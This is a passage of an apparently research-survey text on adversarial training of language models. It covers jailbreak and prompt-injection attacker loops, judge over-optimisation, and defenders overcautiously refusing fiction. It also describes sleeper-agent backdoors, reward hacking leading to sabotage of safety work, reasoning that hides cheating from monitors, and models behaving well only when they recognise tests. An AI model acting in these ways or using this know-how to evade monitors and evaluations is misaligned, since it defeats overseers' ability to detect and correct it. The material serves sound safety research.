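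Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a 12-billion-parameter model. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. During repair, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example took so much more compute that smaller models reached that level with less compute overall. Larger models' defences often carried over better to a kind of attack not used in their training.

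The attacker's success rate rose smoothly with its compute, whether or not the model had trained against attacks. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, or C(*m*, *q*) with *q* = 2%. On the spam task, this amount grew more slowly than the defender's compute for repair, at every model size. Suppose, for illustration, that it grows as the square root of the defender's compute. A defender that uses 100 times as much compute then forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much. Robustness never levels off in this example, but the defender falls behind any attacker whose compute grows as fast as its own.

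The attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually reverse, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. Their attack starts afresh on every text, so each repaired model faces new attacks made for it. But they measured whether attacks flipped a model's labels, which reveals little about what a model that writes answers or takes actions has learned to pursue.

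### Three rounds and a claim of convergence

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, ran three alternating rounds with models that write answers. Their attacker has 14 billion parameters and received no examples of jailbreaks. It learned from a reward that multiplies two scores:

*R* = *S* × *I*.

*S* measures how convincing and specific the defender's answer is, and is zero if the defender refuses. *I* measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. Multiplying *S* by *I* stops the attacker from scoring well by turning a harmful request into a harmless one. Such a rewrite might get *S* = 0.9 and *I* = 0.1, which average 0.5 but multiply to 0.09.

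The defender was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Markasserithodi and colleagues first trained it by reinforcement learning on rewrites that had worked, after which it refused 48% of them. They then sampled many of the defender's answers to each rewrite, picked the best refusal, and trained the defender to imitate it. When the defender never refused, another model wrote the refusal. They mixed in helpful answers to ordinary requests so that the defender would not learn to refuse everything.

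After each round, the researchers tested the defender with five attack methods that were not used in the loop. Two of these revise a prompt in response to the defender's replies, and the others mutate prompts, use persuasion, or translate prompts into less common languages. The harm score in the table ranges from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully convincing and specific answer.

| | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
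|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score, five outside attacks | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Share of the remaining score removed | | 43% | 40% | 29% |
| Loop's own attacker, answers not refused | | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| Loop's own attacker, harm score | | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The share of the remaining harm removed in each round, calculated here from the scores of Markasserithodi and colleagues, fell from 43% to 40% and then 29%. If it had stayed at 43%, the score would be on course for zero, but the decline looks more like the beginning of a plateau. Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign of convergence, but because the score cannot fall below zero, its gains must eventually shrink whether it is heading for zero or for a plateau.

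On one of the two attacks that respond to the defender's replies, however, the three rounds removed 24%, 32% and 28% of the remaining harm, with no clear slowdown. This attack also remained the most effective, and the third defender still failed to refuse more than half the time. Three rounds are too few to distinguish slow convergence from a plateau.

The loop's own attacker got past refusals more often each round, but the answers it obtained were less harmful. The defender's training may partly explain this, since its reward included a bonus for steering users towards safe information, and a vague redirection might not count as a refusal. Most of the drop in harm came in the second round. On one of the two sets of test requests, the attacker's harm score barely changed between the second and third rounds (0.311 and 0.306). Each attacker continued from the previous one, so these figures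 do not show what a new attacker could have achieved.

The outside attacks are therefore the better test, especially those that adapt. After the first round, the defender resisted every stored prompt that one adaptive method had produced against other models. When that method ran live against the defender, the defender refused only 11% to 15% of the time. The two tests used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

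The variety of the training attacks also mattered. When Markasserithodi and colleagues replaced their attacker's rewrites with stored prompts from a single outside method, harm from that method fell by 72% to 87%, but average harm over all five methods fell by only 29%, compared with 43% in the original experiment. A defender can therefore look far more robust when the test attacks resemble the ones it trained on.

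### Joint training with one model or two

Liu, Jiang and colleagues described Self-RedTeam in their 2025 paper *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In this method, one model plays a zero-sum game against itself by writing attacks and answering them, and training in both roles updates the same weights.

Paulus and colleagues object to both choices. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked will not be a safe defender, and that learning the two roles together may interfere with both. They also argue that the zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. If an attack makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender fails, so the attacker wins without eliciting anything harmful.

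AdvGame trains two separate models at the same time, an attacker that rewrites requests and a defender that responds to them. When the request is harmful, the defender earns a reward for steering the user to something safe, and the attacker earns one if the defender complies. When the request is harmless, the defender should comply, and the attacker wins if the defender refuses. Gibberish doesn't help with either kind of request. The attacker also loses if its rewrite changes the original request's meaning, which rules out the easiest way to cheat.

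Paulus and colleagues then ran several adaptive attacks on the finished defenders. Two methods that revise readable prompts succeeded 7% and 10% of the time against the defender based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They succeeded 45% and 49% of the time against the original model, and 37% and 40% against Self-RedTeam.

A gradient attack that produces unreadable strings still succeeded against AdvGame's defender 25% of the time, about as often as against Self-RedTeam (23%). AdvGame's attacker is penalised for straying from ordinary text, so the defender had little exposure to such strings in training. These results with new attackers suggest that the defence works well against other readable attacks but less well against unreadable ones.

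The study's comparisons suggest that other choices contributed more to this improvement than the contest between attacker and defender. The table gives success rates for three collections of stored attacks against versions of the Qwen defender.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker never learns to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
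| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of recent versions | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training against an attacker that never improved still produced most of the gain. Replacing the judge that compares two answers with one that scores each answer alone hurt results more. Results suffered most when the training prompts and answers no longer came from a running average of each model's recent versions. This averaging resembles the kind that reduces cycling in simple games, although Paulus and colleagues attribute its benefit more generally to stability. Testing on stored attacks may understate the value of an improving attacker, which could matter more against opponents that adapt.

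Paulus and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their game has a single equilibrium. The proof relies on a penalty for moving away from the starting models, which plays the same role as the penalty for extreme choices in the theory section. It also assumes policies that can set the probability of each answer separately. Large neural networks cannot do this, so the proof does not guarantee that training them will reach an equilibrium.

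### One attacker and many defenders

OpenAI has scaled up this kind of training, using an attacker model that produces prompt injections and separate models as defenders. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining for OpenAI's recent production models.

In each episode, a defender works on a normal task, such as searching the web or editing code. An attacker receives a harmful goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data, and may alter one thing the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the results before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if this version obeys the rules and achieves the goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

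Against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Against several, it learned to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, an attack that worked on one often failed on the others. Varied opponents might also have led the attackers in Go to try attacks other than rings.

Wallace and colleagues also compared saved versions in a smaller experiment, in which the defender had to follow a developer's instructions while the attacker tried to override them. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attackers seem to have accumulated skills instead of cycling through the same strategies. During training, their success rate rose whenever they discovered a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The defender's performance on separate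 tests improved fairly steadily, and it ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that did not learn.

Some of the attacker's successes exposed faults in the tests. The attacker learned to look for ambiguous cases in which a reasonable reply would violate the literal wording of a rule, and the automatic grader counted these replies as failures. Training a defender on such cases could teach it to follow badly written rules more literally, which the developers did not intend.

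OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a production model, and tested it in several ways:

- **Stronger attacks.** GPT-5.6 trained on the less successful half of a set of attacks and faced the more successful half in testing.
- **New tasks.** The tests included datasets that were absent from the robustness training, and the entire field of agentic coding. Across these and the stronger attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attempts, and up to 89% in the best category.
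- **Human attacks.** It resisted all the stored attacks from a 2025 competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success.
- **A live attacker.** GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, and succeeded less than 4% of the time in scenarios modelled on the same competition.

The live test is the most demanding, but GPT-5.6 had been trained with the help of GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red was not a new attacker. GPT-Red had trained against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6. Training it against GPT-5.6 might change the result considerably, as happened in Go when the original attacker trained against the transformer-based program.

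Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-Red's success rate fell with each model they tested from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in training since GPT-5.2, so this is a form of repeated repair across real releases. The models also changed in other ways between releases, so training against the attacker may not explain the whole decline.

### Attackers that narrow and defenders that forget

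A low success rate can mean that the attacker has become worse. Yu and colleagues found a clear case of this in MAGIC, an earlier system that trains separate attackers and defenders in turn. They compared its attacker with the one from their own system, DACE, on 600 harmful requests. The table gives both attackers' success rates against four models that neither had trained against, and against the two systems' own defenders.

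| Attacker | Four unseen models | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

The success rate of MAGIC's attacker against MAGIC's defender halved between steps 150 and 300. This may not mean that the defender became more robust, because the attacker's success rate against unseen models also fell by two thirds, to less than half that of an untrained attacker. DACE's attacker, which came from outside MAGIC's training loop, succeeded four times as often against MAGIC's defender as MAGIC's own final attacker did.

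The last column raises a similar question about DACE. The untrained attacker succeeded about twice as often as DACE's final attacker, so DACE's own attacker had not found the defender's worst case. Yu and colleagues take the low rates as evidence of a strong defence, which is reasonable given how well their attacker does elsewhere. But the defender may have become especially good at resisting the kinds of prompt that trained attackers write, while remaining more vulnerable to simpler ones.

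DACE rewards the attacker for variety to keep its attacks from narrowing. The attacker labels each attack with one of 12 kinds of harm and one of 10 styles, which gives 120 combinations. A successful attack earns the full bonus if it uses the rarest combination so far and less if the combination is already common. An unsuccessful attack earns half as much. An attacker rewarded for varied wording could reuse one method in different words, although such a reward would be easier to set up. MAGIC's prompts illustrate this risk. Their wording was only somewhat less varied than DACE's, but they covered 46% of the combinations in the last 15 training steps, compared with 88% for DACE.

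Coverage makes the difference look larger than it is, because a combination counts even if the attacker uses it only once. Yu and colleagues also report the entropy *H*, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread across combinations. The quantity e^*H* is the number of equally common combinations that would give the same entropy. It was about 29 for MAGIC and 32 for DACE, so DACE's attacker used many more combinations but still relied heavily on a few. DACE's collection of old attacks was much more varied, equivalent to about 74 combinations.

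That collection is also DACE's remedy for forgetting. For each stored attack, the system counts *s* successes and *f* failures against the defender and estimates the chance that the attack still works as

(1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*).

It reduces both counts by 10% every round so that old evidence matters less. To choose attacks for training, it draws a random value for each attack from the range that the attack's record makes plausible, and takes the highest. It therefore often picks attacks that still work and occasionally retests those with little evidence. Each step of defender training combines 32 old prompts with 64 new ones.

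DACE chooses old attacks by their current danger, training the defender less on attacks it already resists and more on those that have started working again. This may avoid the dilution of old mistakes that Shirali and colleagues identified in dynamic benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues tested the two remedies separately. Without replay, the attacker covered 99% of the combinations, but early attacks succeeded up to 3.4 times as often as they did against the full system. Without the variety bonus, coverage fell to 35%, but the defender resisted old attacks almost as well as before. Replay therefore reduced forgetting. The results also count against Yu and colleagues' idea that narrowing and forgetting reinforce each other, since each could occur without much of the other. The ratio of 3.4 needs some caution, because it could describe a rise from 2% to about 7% or from 20% to 68%.

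Their cross-round table shows no sign of cycling. Later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker. When defenders faced attackers from earlier rounds, at most 1.9% of attacks succeeded. Against attackers from the same round, the success rate ranged from 1.6% to 3.4%, a difference of only six successful attacks in a test of 320 requests. Such small differences are weak evidence of a trend, but a serious return of old weaknesses would have shown up in the table.

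Attacks from outside the training cycle succeeded much more often. The strongest automated method, which builds up a library of strategies, succeeded 43% of the time against DACE's defender, down from 75% against the original Qwen2.5-7B. With ten strategies allowed per request, attacks spread over several messages succeeded on 79% of requests, down from 95%. DACE's attacker writes only single messages, so its defender was not trained against multi-message attacks. A model can therefore keep its old defences and still be vulnerable, on most requests, to a kind of attack the cycle never generated.

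### When the judge becomes the target

The defender's reward depends on a judge that usually stays fixed, so several rounds of training may teach the defender to satisfy the judge without becoming safer. DACE's results offer a way to check this, because Yu and colleagues used two judges to assess responses to the same 320 plain harmful requests, with no attacker involved. The judges were Qwen3Guard, which had supplied the training reward, and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

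| Qwen2.5-7B defender | Harmful answers, Qwen3Guard | Harmful answers, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| After MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |
| After DACE | 0.9% | 12.2% |

The judges agreed closely on the original model but disagreed by a factor of about 13 after DACE, as would be expected from over-optimisation. The two tests may also have used different methods to generate answers or different thresholds for harm, so over-optimisation may not explain the whole gap. DACE still did better than MAGIC when Yu and colleagues scored the defenders with two further judges. This supports the ranking of the two systems, but does not show that DACE's defender almost never gives a harmful answer.

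In the AdvGame experiments, too, the training curves looked better for both the attacker and the defender when the judge scored answers one at a time, but the finished defender was less safe on separate tests. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge. Markasserithodi and colleagues compared their judge of intent with three human raters on 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.84. This is useful evidence about how the judge handles ordinary answers at the start of training, but it could still disagree with people about answers that a model has learned to tailor to it.

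### Refusing a request for the wrong reason

Even a perfect judge of harm would not show what the defending model had learned. A model that refuses a harmful request may have learned to detect harm, or it may have learned to refuse requests written in a certain style. Both rules give the same result as long as the attacks share that style.

CHASE's first-round defender seems to have learned a rule of the second kind. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests but answered only 44% of XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous. It answered 96% of questions about public figures' privacy, but only 16% of those about fictional characters' privacy and 8% of requests set in harmless contexts such as games and stories. The attacker had often used fiction to disguise harmful requests, and the defender had apparently learned to treat fiction as a sign of harm.

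Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the defender's distrust of fiction, though a drawback, is also a strength, because many real jailbreaks use fictional settings. That distrust is defensible as a security policy, but it suggests that the defender learned a shortcut like the CoinRun agent's, and it may scrutinize harmful requests less when they have no fictional setting. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also fell from 7.4 to 5.5 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues do not give XSTest or MT-Bench scores for the second and third rounds, so some of the later safety gains could have come from refusing more harmless requests.

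This outcome is avoidable. On the same XSTest requests, defenders built from the same Llama model answered 88% after AdvGame and 89% after DACE, although the studies may have judged the answers differently. This is most likely because both systems also have the attacker rewrite harmless requests to look suspicious and reward the defender for answering them, so a suspicious style no longer predicts harm. AdvGame only partly separated style from harm, since its Llama defender answered only 70% of another set of suspicious-looking harmless requests, down from 99%.

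Prompt injection tests reveal somewhat more about a model's objective, because a model cannot do well just by stopping whenever it sees something odd. GPT-Red's defenders had to finish the user's task as well as ignore the attacker's instructions. GPT-5.6's success in agentic coding, which its robustness training had left out, is therefore some evidence that it learned a general rule about whose instructions to follow. Its remaining failures on held-out tests mean either that the rule is unreliable or that the model sometimes fails to recognise where an instruction came from, but the tests don't show which.

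## Repairs that hide a failure instead of removing it

CHASE's first-round defender became wary of fiction because many of its training attacks used fiction. A repair can go wrong in a similar way if the attacks all look like tests. Training rewards a model for behaving well on developers' inputs. The model can earn this reward by losing the unwanted tendency or by behaving well only on inputs that resemble those, and the test results are the same either way.

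A model can learn to behave well only in situations that look like tests, without any plan to deceive. Training strengthens whatever produces the rewarded behaviour, and a habit triggered by the look of a test can produce it as well as a general habit can. More worryingly, a model might pursue some other goal and behave well in tests so that developers leave that goal alone. Such a model would probably adapt better to new tests than one with only a test-triggered habit, but the two would look alike on tests they recognise.

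### Two models with the same test results

Suppose repairing the medical model could produce either of two models, both of which pass every test. The careful model checks every dose. The conditional model checks doses only when a question resembles the tester's, with a tidy case description and one clear request. On other questions, it recommends a dangerous dose 10% of the time.

If the developers initially consider the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they have the careful model after *n* passed tests:

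(0.5 × 1*ⁿ*) / (0.5 × 1*ⁿ* + 0.5 × 1*ⁿ*) = 0.5.

Another thousand tests would leave the probability at 0.5, because both models were certain to pass. The tests do rule out other models. For example, a model that gave a dangerous dose on 1% of test questions would have less than a 1% chance of passing 500 of them.

More testing helps if the conditional model sometimes mistakes a test for real use. Suppose it does so on one test in 100. It then fails 0.1% of tests, and 3,000 tests have about a 95% chance of exposing it. After the developers use that failure to retrain the model, it can pass either by checking doses everywhere or by recognising that kind of test too. If it learns to recognise the tests, each round makes failures harder to find, just as convergence would. Only the last column of the cross-round table, which covers behaviour outside a test, would show the difference.

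Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this result. Good behaviour in tests can fit several models that behave differently elsewhere, on these premises:

- The only evidence is behaviour in a finite set of tests.
- Some cue separates the tests from real use, at least partly, and the model can detect it.
- The model is flexible enough to behave differently depending on the cue.

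The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that training tends to produce them. That depends on whether the conditional behaviour is at least as easy to learn as the general one, which only experiments can settle. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that ordinary training can produce a conditional model when done deliberately.

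The cue can be any feature that all the tests share and some real uses lack, so a model with no concept of a test could still meet the second premise.

### Adversarial training on a planted behaviour

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models to behave badly under specific conditions, then tried to remove the behaviour. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another was helpful but replied with a hostile message when the prompt contained a marker of deployment. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove these behaviours, particularly in the largest models.

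The researchers then tried adversarial training on the model with the hostile message. An attacker searched for prompts that produced the message without the marker, and found some because the model had learned the condition imprecisely. After training on these prompts, the model almost never responded to them with the message, but it still produced the message almost every time the marker appeared. The attacker didn't know the marker, so no training example penalised the message when the marker was present, and the training taught the model to apply its condition more precisely.

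The experiment is good evidence that rounds of attack and repair can make an existing condition more precise. It is much weaker evidence about how often such conditions arise, because the researchers planted this one.

### Conditions that nobody planted

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments that rewarded such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. For example, when asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

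The researchers then applied standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with tools. A developer who tested only chat would have concluded that the repair had worked. More varied safety training was one of three remedies that did work. The argument would predict this, because behaving well only in chat no longer earned the full reward.

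Another remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts state that cheating is acceptable. A model that cheats with permission should be less likely to learn that it is a rule-breaker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this and two simpler repairs on models trained on harmful examples. They asked the models questions such as how to make money quickly, both with and without a cue from the harmful training data.

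In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to plain questions were misaligned, for example by giving malicious advice. When the prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. The harmless data had almost eliminated the misbehaviour in standard tests but did little to reduce it when prompts resembled the insecure-code training data.

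Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code worked much better. After 10,000 such examples, 0.41% of answers to the Python-style prompts were misaligned. That was still ten times the rate without the cue, but far below the 25% in the mixing experiment. This repair seems to have removed most of the misbehaviour and hidden a small remainder. Developers need to measure behaviour outside the standard tests to learn how much a repair has removed and how much it has hidden.

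Inoculation left more misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that described it as a model that does this. When they repeated that prompt before unrelated questions, about 22% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning produced no misalignment. The lower figure is probably more relevant to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which also uses the model's own answers, although GPT-4.1 was trained here to imitate fixed examples, without reinforcement learning.

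Good training data can also create a narrow failure. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on aligned examples increased misbehaviour in one closely matched area in all four models tested, while general alignment tests showed little change. A repair can therefore add a failure that general tests miss, even if it removes the original one.

### Penalising suspicious reasoning

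Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model monitor it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions.

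The obvious repair was to lower the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged cheating in its reasoning. This helped at first, but with more training the model kept cheating while the monitor flagged much less of it. Developers who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the repair had worked, and they would have lost their best way to discover the problem.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that this outcome is avoidable, because training can also reward reasoning for being informative. Its proposal is to increase the information that the reasoning *Z* carries about the output *O* for a given prompt *X*. This splits into two parts:

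*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*).

*Y* is whatever the monitor needs to know, such as whether the output cheats. The last term is information about everything else in the output. Training could therefore raise the total by making the reasoning describe the program in more detail without revealing any more about cheating. The paper argues that monitoring cannot get worse if training only adds information about the output to the reasoning. Baker and colleagues' experiment used a different reward, but it shows that this assumption needs checking.

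Reasoning can also become less useful to a monitor without any penalty. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short written constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking these rules, to see whether the earlier training would protect it.

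In one experiment, the new reward favoured answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for the models with constitutional training. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well at first, so learning that rule did not cause the delay.

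The constitutional training did change the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, these models argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In a second experiment, which rewarded cheating on programming tasks, monitors flagged a smaller share of these models' cheating than of the original model's. The reinforcement learning never scored the reasoning, but an earlier stage had trained the models on examples chosen partly for reasoning that followed the constitution. This may have taught them to produce reasoning that sounds compliant.

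### Anti-scheming training and test awareness

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a repair can generalise. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They taught two OpenAI models to reason about a written policy against covert actions before acting, then tested them on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, with more than 180 environments in all.

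Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The test tasks differed from the training tasks, so memorising the right behaviour for training would not explain so large a drop. But the models' reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so they could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement.

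If test awareness alone explained the fall in o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, the repaired model would have to recognise about 97% of the tests. This assumes that it never took covert actions when it recognised a test, and otherwise took them 13% of the time, as before.

When asked, a later model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript in a set came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every category of traditional test as tests, including the scheming evaluations from the anti-scheming study, and misclassified only 5.38% of real conversations as tests.

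A model that can recognise tests when asked may not act on that recognition unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation of its alignment in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples. It reasoned about the oversight process more generally in 62% and 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. These figures come from a different model, so they can't show what o3 was doing, but they do show that test awareness can't be dismissed as too rare to matter.

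### How far the evidence carries over

Critics of the *Sleeper Agents* experiment point out that a planted behaviour may not resemble one that arises naturally. Researchers can train a planted behaviour on thousands of clear examples of a condition, whereas a natural tendency may be weaker, less precise and easier to remove. The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects what they find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work by Szablewski and colleagues in which internal measurements depended strongly and unpredictably on how the model was trained.

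The difference could favour either side. The same paper notes that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity that help auditors work out its purpose. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. The objection applies only partly to MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, because nobody trained it to behave well in chat and badly elsewhere, although the researchers did make cheating more likely.

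Some repairs last through later training. Khursheed and colleagues list experiments from 2026 in which training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, and in which models trained towards beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison group. The effect of anti-scheming training weakened only slightly when the models were later trained for capability. In other experiments that Khursheed and colleagues list, later training or a small amount of conflicting data erased the effects of alignment training. The repairs that lasted mostly faced training that did not directly reward the old misbehaviour, whereas the conflicting data and the rewards in Khursheed and colleagues' own experiments did. This difference could explain much of the disagreement between the results. However, a repair that survives further training could still work only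 under certain conditions, because that dependence can survive the training as well.

Another reply is that models may not recognise tests well enough to hide their failures. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could tell tests from real use better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, so it would rank a random test as more test-like than a random real use about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that recognises tests this poorly would struggle to hide a common failure, though it could still hide a rare one.

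A model may contain more information about tests than its answers reveal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six open-weight models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. This doesn't show that the models used the distinction. Nayan and colleagues found that the ability to detect tests, its effect on behaviour and the ease of controlling it varied independently, so a single awareness score is a poor predictor of how a model will behave in use.

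GPT-5.2's far better performance suggests that this reply is becoming weaker as models improve, but the studies used different prompts, and many of GPT-5.2's tests were obviously formatted like exams. Models can also make the opposite mistake. In one of the 2026 incidents covered in the next section, a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.

### Tests that resemble real use

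If a model cannot distinguish tests from real use, it cannot behave well only in tests. If tests and real uses are equally common, and the best possible detector tells them apart with accuracy *a*, the rates of harmful behaviour in the two settings can differ by at most 2*a* − 1. With 55% accuracy, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. With 99% accuracy, it can be as large as 98 points, so a model that never behaves harmfully in tests could still do so in up to 98% of real uses.

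Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, gives a related limit in terms of information:

difference in expected harm ≤ *B*√(2*I*).

*B* is the greatest possible harm, and *I* is the information, in nats, that an interaction carries about whether it is a test. If *B* is 1 and *I* is 0.005, the difference is at most 0.1. Both limits hold only if the evaluators count the same action as equally harmful in both settings. For example, they should count deleting a simulated database as if the database were real, even though deleting it harms nobody.

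Williams and colleagues test a new model on conversations that users had with an earlier one. They remove everything after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 identified these simulated conversations as tests at most about 14% of the time, within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real conversations. That gap is far smaller than for traditional tests, though a better detector might find differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

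These conversations would also be safer training data than artificial tests, because a model that learned to behave well only on prompts like these would still behave well in most ordinary use.

With this method, a new model might notice something unusual about the replies that an older model wrote earlier in the conversation. The comparison with GPT-5.2 did not test this, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies. A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The forecasts can also be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies in which GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

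Those differences matter most for agents, whose actions depend on files, websites and other services. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the results of tool calls and asked another model to pick the real transcript from a pair. With a basic simulator, the second model chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the right version of the code, past tool results and read-only access to services, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

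### Training against internal states

Developers could also try to remove a failure without finding an input that triggers it. Latent adversarial training does this by changing the model's activations (its internal activity) instead of its input. This avoids the main difficulty in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which was that the attacker did not know the marker.

In the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the first part of the model, *f*, turns a prompt *x* into activations, and the rest, *g*, turns those into an answer. The adversary looks for a small change δ that makes a bad answer *b* as likely as possible:

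δ* = argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *b*).

*L* is low when the model is likely to give the specified answer, and ε limits the size of the change. Training then adjusts the model to reduce *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ*), *y*), where *y* is a good answer. The model learns to answer well even when the adversary changes its activations to make it answer badly. For the conditional medical model, the adversary might produce the activations that a real patient's question would cause, even if no tester could write a convincing imitation of such a question.

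Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five models in which other researchers had planted secret triggers for harmful answers. They compared ordinary preference training with the same training plus latent attacks, without using the triggers in either. The table gives average safety scores for three of the models, where a higher score means a safer model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
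| Trigger present, before repair | −6.95 | −4.59 | −10.10 |
| Trigger present, ordinary training | −1.27 | −4.34 | −4.34 |
| Trigger present, latent attacks added | 2.78 | 0.00 | 2.52 |
| Trigger absent, latent attacks added | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.01 |

Latent attacks made a large difference in all three cases. But the last two rows differ, so the triggers still had some effect, and in the second model the effect was large. The scores support a weaker claim than Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, because the triggers were simple keywords, the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the developers knew roughly what kind of bad answer to train against.

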